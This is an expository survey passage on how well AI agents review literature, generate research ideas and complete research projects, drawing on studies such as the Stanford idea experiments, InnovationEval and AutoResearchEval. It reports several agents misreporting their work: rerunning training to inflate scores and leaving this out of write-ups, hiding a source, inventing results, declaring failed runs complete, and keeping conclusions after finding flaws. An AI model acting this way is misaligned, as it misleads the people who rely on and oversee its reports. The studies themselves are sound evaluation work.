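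One confirmed case was a proposal from Si and colleagues for estimating a language model's uncertainty. It described a "resonance graph" where a 2023 paper had used a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected. The rest of the method also matched that paper. Expert reviewers in the earlier study hadn't noticed, probably because they were asked to rate the proposal's novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

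The proposals had also passed an automatic check. For each proposal, a language model searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, selected the ten most similar papers and compared each one with the proposal. This check removed only about 1% of proposals.

To see why plagiarism checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as proposals. When shown a proposal next to its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognized the copying about 89% of the time. Search was their weak point, and they succeeded only 51% and 69% of the time, respectively, when they first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a literature search system, caught none of the 36 proposals tried on them.

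Better search should therefore improve novelty checks, and today's agents probably miss fewer sources than the models in this experiment. But each disguised proposal came from a single paper, which makes it easier to trace than an idea with several sources. And even with library access, the best tool in McGuire's test missed a fifth of the relevant articles.

Gupta and Pruthi's experts did not examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems reuse work more often than people do. It does show that closely copied work can still receive high ratings for novelty. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model can reproduce a method from its training data without a record of its source.

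More recent evidence suggests that developers still often neglect the problem. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them but reported a method of verifying novelty for only 38%. They treat the second figure as approximate because their two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. Anthropic found that its November 2026 model reviews literature well but judges novelty poorly, which suggests that the best models can still have one skill without the other.

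### How far the evidence of maturity extends

Ai2 calls literature understanding "the most mature area for scientific research agents", which is a fair description of finding papers and writing cited answers. These skills are already valuable to a scientist who has a question and can check the results, because an agent that finds four-fifths of the relevant papers could save days of searching. But when an agent runs a project alone, no scientist is there to notice a missing paper or an unreliable study.

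There is much less evidence about spotting what is missing from a literature. McGuire compared the research directions that three tools proposed with the open questions in the published review. Two came close to some of those questions, but all three proposed directions broader than the Spanish plume literature. The comparison covers only one topic, and agreement with a review is a limited test because the reviewers may have overlooked the most valuable gap.

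An agent's ability to change its plan as results come in is even harder to test, because the test must include both an experiment to run and papers to read. Wu tested a small part of this by changing the sources behind finished reports, and ClaimWriter carried the changed facts into its revisions more often than the other methods did. A research agent would also have to decide whether a new paper makes its current experiment pointless, or whether a surprising measurement means it should read work from another field. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, agents' literature reviews received praise in papers that the graders rejected, so an agent can describe earlier work well without using it to produce good research.

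## Generating research ideas

Proposing ideas on a given topic, choosing among ideas and finding a problem that nobody has posed are different skills, and a researcher can be good at one and poor at another. If a supervisor asks for a study of how language models handle long inputs, a student can propose several experiments on that topic. With ten proposals and time for one, the student then has to predict which is most likely to produce a useful result. A student whom nobody has asked about long inputs might instead notice that models keep missing facts in the middle of a document and decide that this is worth studying.

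Tests of AI agents mostly cover proposing ideas on a given topic, though how much of the problem the agent receives varies. To build FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues represented each source paper as a tree. The root is a broad question, such as whether language models exhibit social biases. The branches are narrower questions, and the leaves are experiments with a fixed dataset, method and measure. An agent gets the question one level above a leaf. If it started from the root, it would also have to work out which narrower question to ask. The original researchers also had to come up with the broad question.

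### What idea benchmarks measure

IdeaBench and ResearchBench focus on how novel and feasible a model's proposed research directions are, according to Wang and colleagues. LiveIdeaBench similarly evaluates very short ideas. Its prompt, reproduced in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), gives the model a keyword and requests a scientific idea of at most 100 words. The keyword sets the topic, and the limit leaves little room for a plan.

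Other designers compare a model's ideas with a published one. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) draws on 3,495 papers from leading AI conferences. For each paper, a model reads the earlier work that inspired it and proposes ideas, and part of the model's score depends on how those ideas compare with the published paper. This gives graders something concrete to check, but it rewards a model for taking the same next step as one group of researchers. A better idea based on the same earlier work would get little credit in this comparison. The reading list is also a strong hint, because whoever compiled it knew which paper the work had inspired.

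Benchmarks from 2026 still grade mostly text. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) has 100 tasks with rubrics and adds feasibility constraints. *LigBench* (2026) aligns its ratings with human judgments and suggests using them as a reward for training models to generate ideas. If the ratings don't measure whether an idea works, that training could produce models whose ideas merely read well.

Rating ideas one at a time can also hide repetition, because a model could get a good average score while proposing variations on a few themes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the distribution of model ideas with the distribution of ideas in human-written papers.

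In *InnoGym*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) went further and had agents carry out their ideas. They began with 197 problems, mainly from competitions, and kept 18 for which good solutions exist but nobody knows the best possible one. Each solution gets two scores. Its performance gain is its performance minus that of the best known solution. Its novelty is its distance from the most similar known solution, as judged by an AI agent, or zero if it breaks the task's constraints. Suppose the best known method scores 80 and a new one scores 84, at distances of 20, 60 and 70 from three known methods. The gain is 4 and the novelty is 20, because one close precedent is enough to make a method unoriginal.

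Two scores let graders tell a refinement of an old method from a different method that does equally well. A very unusual method that performs much worse counts as unsuccessful exploration. Some agents scored high on novelty, but their methods were too fragile to bring much gain. The main runs used DeepSeek-V3.1, which is well behind current models. Zhang and colleagues also left out problems with no known solution, because nobody could score those reliably. Even in this test, people had posed every problem and shown that it could be solved.

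### Human and model ideas in a blind comparison

Two experiments at Stanford University compared a model's ideas directly with those of human experts. For the earlier one, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, and the five best ideas earned a further $1,000. Every proposal was about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers, and addressed one of seven topics, such as factuality, coding or social bias. The team matched each human idea with an AI agent's idea on the same topic, so a preference for certain topics couldn't explain a difference in scores.

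The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates. The model then ranked the rest by comparing pairs of proposals over five rounds, matching proposals with similar records in each round. Because this ranking was imperfect, the team added a third group of 49 ideas that the study's first author picked by hand from the agent's output, only 17 of which were also among the model's top choices.

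A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell human ideas from AI ideas did no better than chance. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. They wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored every proposal from 1 to 10 on five measures. The averages were as follows.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | Agent's ideas, ranked by the model | Agent's ideas, picked by an author |
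|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The agent's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. Its lead in excitement was significant in two of these three analyses for the ideas the model had ranked. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance.

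The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the experiment compared the agent's top picks with fairly ordinary ideas from researchers.

The ratings were also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and tested how well one half predicted which ideas the other put in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same measure gave 71.9% for papers about language models at a major AI conference. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers therefore seem to have favored proposals that sounded new and exciting, though they missed the copied method that Gupta and Pruthi later found among the agent's ideas.

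Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, so generating more mostly produced repeats. The agent also had no reliable way to find the best of those 200, because the best automatic judge the team tried agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time. The reviewers barely agreed with one another, so this figure doesn't show that the judge was much worse than a person.

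### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers turn the proposals into finished projects. Forty-three people each completed a project, 19 using a human idea and 24 using one from the agent. They chose their preferred topics, but the team assigned the idea at random and didn't reveal its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

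| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the agent's ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The agent's ideas dropped by significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the agent's ideas seemed better before execution than they turned out to be, and much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

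Poor execution of the agent's ideas doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Reviewers gave the code for both groups the same average score and found the projects about equally faithful to the proposals. People with an agent's idea spent less time on it, 94 hours against 113 for the other group, which may have made a small difference.

Some of the agent's plans were also too ambitious. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which reviewers of the proposal liked. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and reviewers of the paper then criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the agent's ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the agent's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the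 human ideas.

The larger change was that reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and several wrote that they had assumed it would when they scored it. One of the agent's ideas, for making a model more empathetic, got a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Another turned out to need a lot of computation.

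Some problems, such as a missing comparison with an obvious alternative, were visible in the proposals, but reviewers almost entirely overlooked them until they saw the experiments. Better reviewing might catch such faults early, but it can't catch problems that only appear in the results. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea can't make it less original. The first ratings may have partly reflected how the proposals presented their ideas.

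Ideas' scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of their scores afterward. Among the agent's ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting after someone carried them out. That pattern is uncertain because it comes from 24 ideas, but it is a good reason not to train models on ratings of proposals alone.

Both experiments covered only prompting research and used a model from 2024, so they can't show how good today's models' ideas are. The follow-up also didn't allow changes to the method, so it tested the proposals only as written. Researchers ordinarily revise a method after disappointing first results, and some ideas are valuable mainly because they lead to better ones.

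### A search for a new training method

In InnovationEval, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, much stronger models had to come up with ideas and carry them out. They had to invent a technique for post-training, the further training of a language model after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing baseline. The evaluators compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. A different technique with a similar gain would also have counted as a success.

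Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on a single GPU. Owen reports that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique, assessed generously, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline.

But Sol's technique also made training much slower. When the evaluators compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, 15% of SDPO's gain remained, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even this small improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

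Both models had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. A useless method can therefore appear to work if someone repeats it often enough and reports the best run. According to the transcripts, both models knew that the reruns would make their scores look better than they were. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how novel the methods were.

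Before Epoch AI finished the write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models didn't have to come up with the idea, so their runs show how well they could execute it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never named the technique as its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The evaluators also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, so having the right idea wasn't enough.

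InnovationEval has so far used one target paper, and agents might do better or worse on another. The evaluators also knew in advance that the target had succeeded. Many human researchers try to improve post-training and fail, and few publish their failures. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match SDPO either. The agents fell short of one successful project, which doesn't show that they did worse than researchers usually do.

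The lack of internet access may also have made the agents look weaker. Epoch AI will need a new target whenever new models have learned the answer to the old one, and it plans to repeat the test with other innovations. Owen notes that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### New ideas in a community of 936 agents

In November 2026 the preprint platform alphaXiv and researchers at many universities published *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. For 12 weeks, 936 autonomous agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models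 with at most 14 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

The team compared the agents' work with human research in two ways, which gave results of very different sizes. In one, two Gemini models, given no information about the authors, scored 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints from the same months on a ten-point scale. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on experimental rigor, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 on significance.

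The other comparison was about continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, which is the problem of training a model on new material without making it forget what it learned before. The team looked at 125 of the agents' studies and 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. Among the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% for the agents.

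Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts" than people. The comparison with conference papers supports this, but conferences reject most submissions, partly for lack of novelty, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. The agents' community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so its agents had less reason than human authors to present something as new.

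The comparison with preprints avoids most of this problem, but it relies on language models to judge novelty. Elsewhere in the same study, all 21 hosted judge configurations that read only the text failed a basic check with scrambled words, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 0.39 points. Both comparisons still point in the same direction, and the difference between 90% and 20% is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

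Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that the team has released all the papers, code, reviews and chat logs. Researchers could eventually use these records to check whether agents considered more original ideas and dropped them, or never had them.

### Weak ideas, weak selection or weak execution

Agents could fail to produce new results because their ideas are poor, because they choose the wrong ones, or because they can't make good ideas work. If the ideas are poor, a researcher could supply them and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent chooses badly, the researcher could pick from its list. If the agent can't carry out good ideas, better coding agents might be enough.

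In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) says that autonomous agents have a "limited ideation radius" and tend to search shortsightedly, making whichever change improves the score next. Ha's proposed system lets people take part in the work, and a development version helped produce a paper that an artificial-life conference accepted. But one accepted paper can't show what the human contribution added.

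Human researchers carried out all the ideas in the Stanford follow-up, so the agent's coding ability had no effect on the results. However, the experiment can't fully distinguish between weak ideas and poor selection. People or models chose each of the agent's proposals from a pool of about 200 based on how it read, which tends to favor proposals that promise too much. The pool may have contained better ideas that looked duller. To find out, researchers could carry out a random sample of the pool alongside the top-ranked ideas, though each project would take about 100 hours.

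In the 2024 experiment, ideas picked by a human expert received an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the model's own picks from the same pool. That suggests better selection could help, but reviewers scored only the proposals, and the follow-up showed how misleading those scores can be.

InnovationEval's main runs can't separate the three explanations, since the agents had to invent, choose and implement a technique. The runs with models that already knew about SDPO isolate execution. Those models also fell short, so weak execution must be at least part of the problem. But weak ideas may also be to blame, because the agents without access to the paper produced nothing comparable to SDPO. Fable 5.1 started with a good idea but dropped it after experiments that may have failed because of its own implementation. An agent that can't tell a bad idea from a bad implementation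 will also choose badly among ideas.

The study of 936 agents can't cleanly separate the explanations either. High scores for rigor suggest that careless experiments were not the main reason for the lack of new concepts, although running a careful test is easier than building a method that beats the best existing one. Maier describes controlled trials in which agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. With that kind of selection, a community could have plenty of ideas and still pursue few of them.

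Mathematics provides some evidence against the view that agents simply lack ideas. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own directions while working on 12 construction problems and two further case studies. They obtained new results on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. They also proved theorems that explain how some of their constructions work. On such problems an agent can quickly check whether a construction is valid and beats the record, so it doesn't need good judgment to discard most of its bad ideas. That fits the view that poor selection holds agents back in fields where checking is slow, but new ideas may also be easier to have in mathematical constructions.

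In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, which is another reason to doubt that poor ideas are the whole problem. All three weaknesses probably matter, to degrees that vary by field and model. A direct test would have people and agents swap roles at each step, with some agents carrying out human ideas and some people choosing among agents' ideas. Existing experiments cover only a few of these combinations and use models from different years.

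### Finding a problem nobody posed

None of these experiments fully tests whether an agent can find a worthwhile problem when no one gives it a topic. A benchmark can hardly test this, because its designers need to know what a good answer looks like before they can grade one. A field can also take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) tried to hand over as much of this step as possible to a coding agent. The agent started from recent technologies and looked for problems in other fields that they might help solve. It checked the candidate questions for known faults and got a critique from a different model. Then it carried out the study on a laptop, and a reviewer from another model family reran the work before the agent revised its paper. In all five final runs, the agent completed a paper without research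 input from people during the run. Fujimura reported every run, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best paper.

People still influenced what the agent worked on. During 13 development runs, changes to the one- or two-sentence description of the research area coincided with large shifts in the questions the agent considered and chose. Fujimura eventually settled on new technology applied to a societal problem. If an agent's sense of what matters depends this much on a sentence in its instructions, it has not completely taken over the choice of problem, though human researchers also respond to what funders and supervisors ask for.

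The agents on the shared preprint server found many problems of their own within the topics they received. But in most of their continual learning studies, they diagnosed a fault in an artificial testbed they had built and offered no solution. Such a fault may not matter to anyone else. Where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

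AI reviewers who read only the papers judged the five from Fujimura's system to be at or near workshop level. They were judging the finished work, and a competent paper can answer a question that wasn't worth asking. A panel of researchers could judge the questions more directly by reading them without the papers and deciding which they would work on themselves. However, the Stanford experiments showed that experts can be quite wrong about an idea before someone has tried it.

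## Carrying a project from start to finish

An agent with a good question still has to complete every later stage of the project. High scores on separate stages don't guarantee that it will, because errors accumulate and agents often do worse on a stage within a project than when tested on that stage alone.

### How errors compound

Suppose a project has six stages and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The project succeeds only if all six stages do, which happens with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

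An agent can also check its work. Suppose it notices 80% of its failed stages and retries each of those once, again with a 90% chance of success. Each stage then succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972, and all six stages succeed with probability 0.972⁶, or 84%.

Both results assume that the stages are independent. Without that assumption, an agent that scores 90% on every stage could finish anywhere from 40% to 90% of projects. It finishes 90% if the same 10% of projects fail at every stage, and 40% if a different 10% fail at each stage. If some projects are hard throughout, failures will cluster in those projects and the overall success rate will be higher than 53%.

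The assumptions about checking are also generous, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem may test its answer against the same misunderstanding. Such a circular check cannot expose the mistake. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 projects that physicists had taken from their own research. When experts read the failed attempts of GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models, they often found checks of this kind.

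Retrying may not help much either. GPT-6 Astra attempted each project in *FrontierPhysics* three times and passed 23% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, it would have passed at least once on 55% of the projects. It did so on only 30%, because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

Some agents don't notice that anything is wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of ten models in Anthropic's Claude Code harness in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. A person who relied on that message would have accepted most of the failed work. Runs in which agents caught and fixed an error may not be among the failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their errors.

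Noticing errors may also get harder as a project goes on. The test environment *InquiTree* sometimes gives agents a plausible but false experimental result. When asked about such results in isolation, many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During a long investigation, the share of false results that led an agent to repeat the study could be even lower. The models date from 2025, and the two measures aren't quite equivalent because an agent may doubt a result and still move on.

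### A neuroscience pipeline

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested the independence assumption more directly by giving agents the same stages separately and together. The pipeline analyzes videos of fruit flies whose neurons scientists control with light. It has seven stages:

- tracking each fly's body
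- converting the tracks to common coordinates
- computing features of the flies' behavior
- classifying when a fly is walking
- locating 21 points on its body
- dividing each leg's motion into steps
- testing whether the change in neural activity affected how long a leg stays on the ground

An agent passed a stage if its solution was about as good as the scientists' own.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and attempted each task three times. When the stages were separate tasks, nearly all the agents could compute the behavioral features and classify walking, and most could locate the body points, but none could track the flies' bodies. Since the full pipeline needs every stage to succeed, its failure is unsurprising. The full pipeline runs are more informative about the stages that agents could do separately.

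| Stage (a score of 1.0 is a pass) | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, whole pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating body points | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Classifying walking | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Final statistical test | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Horstmann and colleagues scored the first two of these stages on separate test data, so mistakes earlier in the pipeline can't explain the lower scores. The agents had the same instructions for each stage in both settings but did simpler work in the longer task. Claude Code trained its body-point models for less time, and Codex skipped a standard step that it had used every time in the separate task. Nearly half of the models that agents submitted for the two stages didn't follow the required format and couldn't be evaluated.

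The final statistical test depends on earlier results. When the team supplied correct body tracks, every attempt at the test still failed. When it supplied correct results from all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed two of three attempts and Codex one of three. Bad inputs were therefore most of the problem at that stage, but errors in body tracking alone did not explain the failures.

Agents did worst where they had to judge their own work without a metric. In six of the eight body-tracking trials where the agent made several versions, it didn't submit its best one, and in four it submitted something worse than its first. Agents often looked at images of their results, as a scientist would, but missed obvious errors or explained them away. When the task was locating body points, and they had labeled examples and a score, they submitted their best version in nine of 11 trials.

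The agents also misjudged how long training had been running. In four cases, an agent stopped a training process after claiming that it had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agent had mistaken the combined time of many processors for elapsed time. A short test on a small dataset would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

The study covers only one pipeline, and both models it tested are well behind today's best. But its agents at least had a known output to produce at each stage. In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide which stages it needs and when to go back to an earlier one.

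### Two unpublished papers

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are the closest test of this. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers posed the papers' central questions without suggesting a method. Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model credit for each question, plus a separate budget for GPUs, and could check at any time how much it had left. The goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

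One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether traits of language models' personas, such as cheerfulness, could be measured, combined and controlled by changing a model's weights. The other, from a group that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions about tables of data after seeing a few labeled rows. These models can become less accurate without anyone noticing when new data differ from the examples, so the agent had to design an alarm that would detect the drop in accuracy but ignore harmless changes in the data.

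The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, and rejected both.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| References, agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
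| References, authors' paper | 52 | 69 |
| Share of model credit used | just over a third | about 40% |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented GPU machines that kept crashing, collected reviews by email and typeset complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, which the team repaired. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

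The agents also reported their work fairly honestly. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them one by one, and the team found no sign that the agents hid or distorted experiments to support a better story.

Kirgis and colleagues blame the failures on five weaknesses. The most basic was poor judgment about what counts as good research. The persona agent chose five traits by hand, trained the model on text full of characteristic words, and then measured the traits mainly by counting those words. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without a deeper change in behavior.

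The table agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked in its tests, and concluded that no such signal could beat ordinary methods. Nguyen agreed from experience that those particular signals don't work, but called the broader conclusion a "proof by example" because the agent had generalized from only the signals it tried. The agent proposed a different alarm, which Nguyen considered largely a copy of earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones.

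The agents also lacked creativity once their first plans had failed. Their first hypotheses were close to the original authors' early ideas, but the agents started with the most ambitious one, tested it on small or artificial datasets, rejected it and moved to something safer. David Africa, a co-author of the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

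Weak tests can lead a researcher with several ideas to reject the ones that work. Suppose an agent has six approaches, each with a 20% chance of being right. With reliable tests, it has a 74% chance of finding at least one that works. If the tests miss half of the approaches that work, that chance falls to 47%, and the agent may conclude that it has ruled out all six.

Something like this may have happened with the table agent, which considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a fundamentally different approach. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when the first of its three candidates gave some positive results.

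That inability to backtrack was the third weakness. The agents corrected themselves on a small scale, by rerunning experiments and adding checks. They could also have started over with subordinate agents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The task required a paper and gave them no option to report failure, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results.

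The agents also used their resources badly. Both had more than half of their model credit left at the end, and one declared the project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

The fifth weakness was instruction drift, meaning that the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subordinate agent judged that they had explored enough. They acknowledged these rules early on but later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one of the two agents used its credit for the best outside review tool. When a model's working memory fills up, the harness replaces earlier material with a summary,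 which can leave out instructions.

The team repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This run used a better dataset, with real-world changes. But its experiments were again too small, it made no original contribution, and some of its figures were badly formatted. It had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the chosen one at scale or writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report no author's score for this run.

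### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. Both were also empirical studies aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on less ambitious questions.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. But the AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same objections. It usually gave a weak reject where the human reviewers gave a clear one, so bias may have lowered the scores but probably didn't change the decision to reject. The AI reviewer's agreement is limited evidence, though, because it rejected every draft it saw and may be unable to recognize a good paper.

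The agents were not compared with humans working under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and an expert with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents needed more money, but a weaker one to the claim that they needed more time, because people often get new ideas while a problem remains unsolved for weeks.

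The OpenClaw bug crashed the agent's session 14 times in the table project and five times in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its memory with each restart. This could have contributed to the instruction drift. But the papers had similar faults despite the different numbers of crashes, and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes in a different harness.

The team helped the agents by extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking for a rewrite because the first versions were so hard to read. It also raised the reasoning setting for the main runs because two earlier runs without step-by-step reasoning had gone worse.

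Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself explosively soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. One of them also co-wrote the original paper on tables. To limit any bias, the team surveyed 12 collaborators before sharing results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections didn't surprise most of them. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their first beliefs.

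### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

A larger test from August 2026 found similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent learns what earlier work had established and what puzzle remained, but not what the paper did or found. Thirty tasks have a target to beat, and the other 70 are open-ended. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, producing 800 trajectories.

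Experts read complete trajectories, including the code, logs and data, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Three of them then labeled a sample of 50 trajectories over five rounds, refining the definitions as they went. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An AI judge labeled all 800 trajectories. It could open the agent's files and run the agent's code, and it had to support every label with evidence, such as a line in a log. On the 50 trajectories that experts had also labeled, its kappa with them was 0.75 for the individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes they belong to. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, scored 0.53 and 0.62. Many failures can't be seen without the files, for example when a report describes a method that the code never used.

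The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per trajectory. Only 8% were engineering faults such as crashes, although seven of the 45 patterns are engineering faults. This low share fits the shadow evaluations, in which the engineering also went well.

The most common pattern, which the judge found in 82.5% of trajectories, was that the agent discovered a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged. In one case, an agent found that a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs did 22.4% better than a neural network. But the network had barely learned anything and was hardly more accurate than always predicting the average. The agent wrote in its self-review that its main finding was "uninterpretable", yet it opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. It could have retrained the network or added an obvious comparison, but it did neither.

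Another agent was scored on its average across six sub-problems. One sub-problem's score was −12.1, which pulled the average down to about −2. The agent identified this as the main problem, but after one failed attempt to fix it, spent the rest of its budget on an easier sub-problem. That raised an already good score from 0.38 to 0.79 but barely changed the average.

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a loop of checking their results against the evidence, revising what the evidence doesn't support, and asking whether their approach was sound. In the most common pattern, the agent has already done the checking, which suggests that revision is often the missing part.

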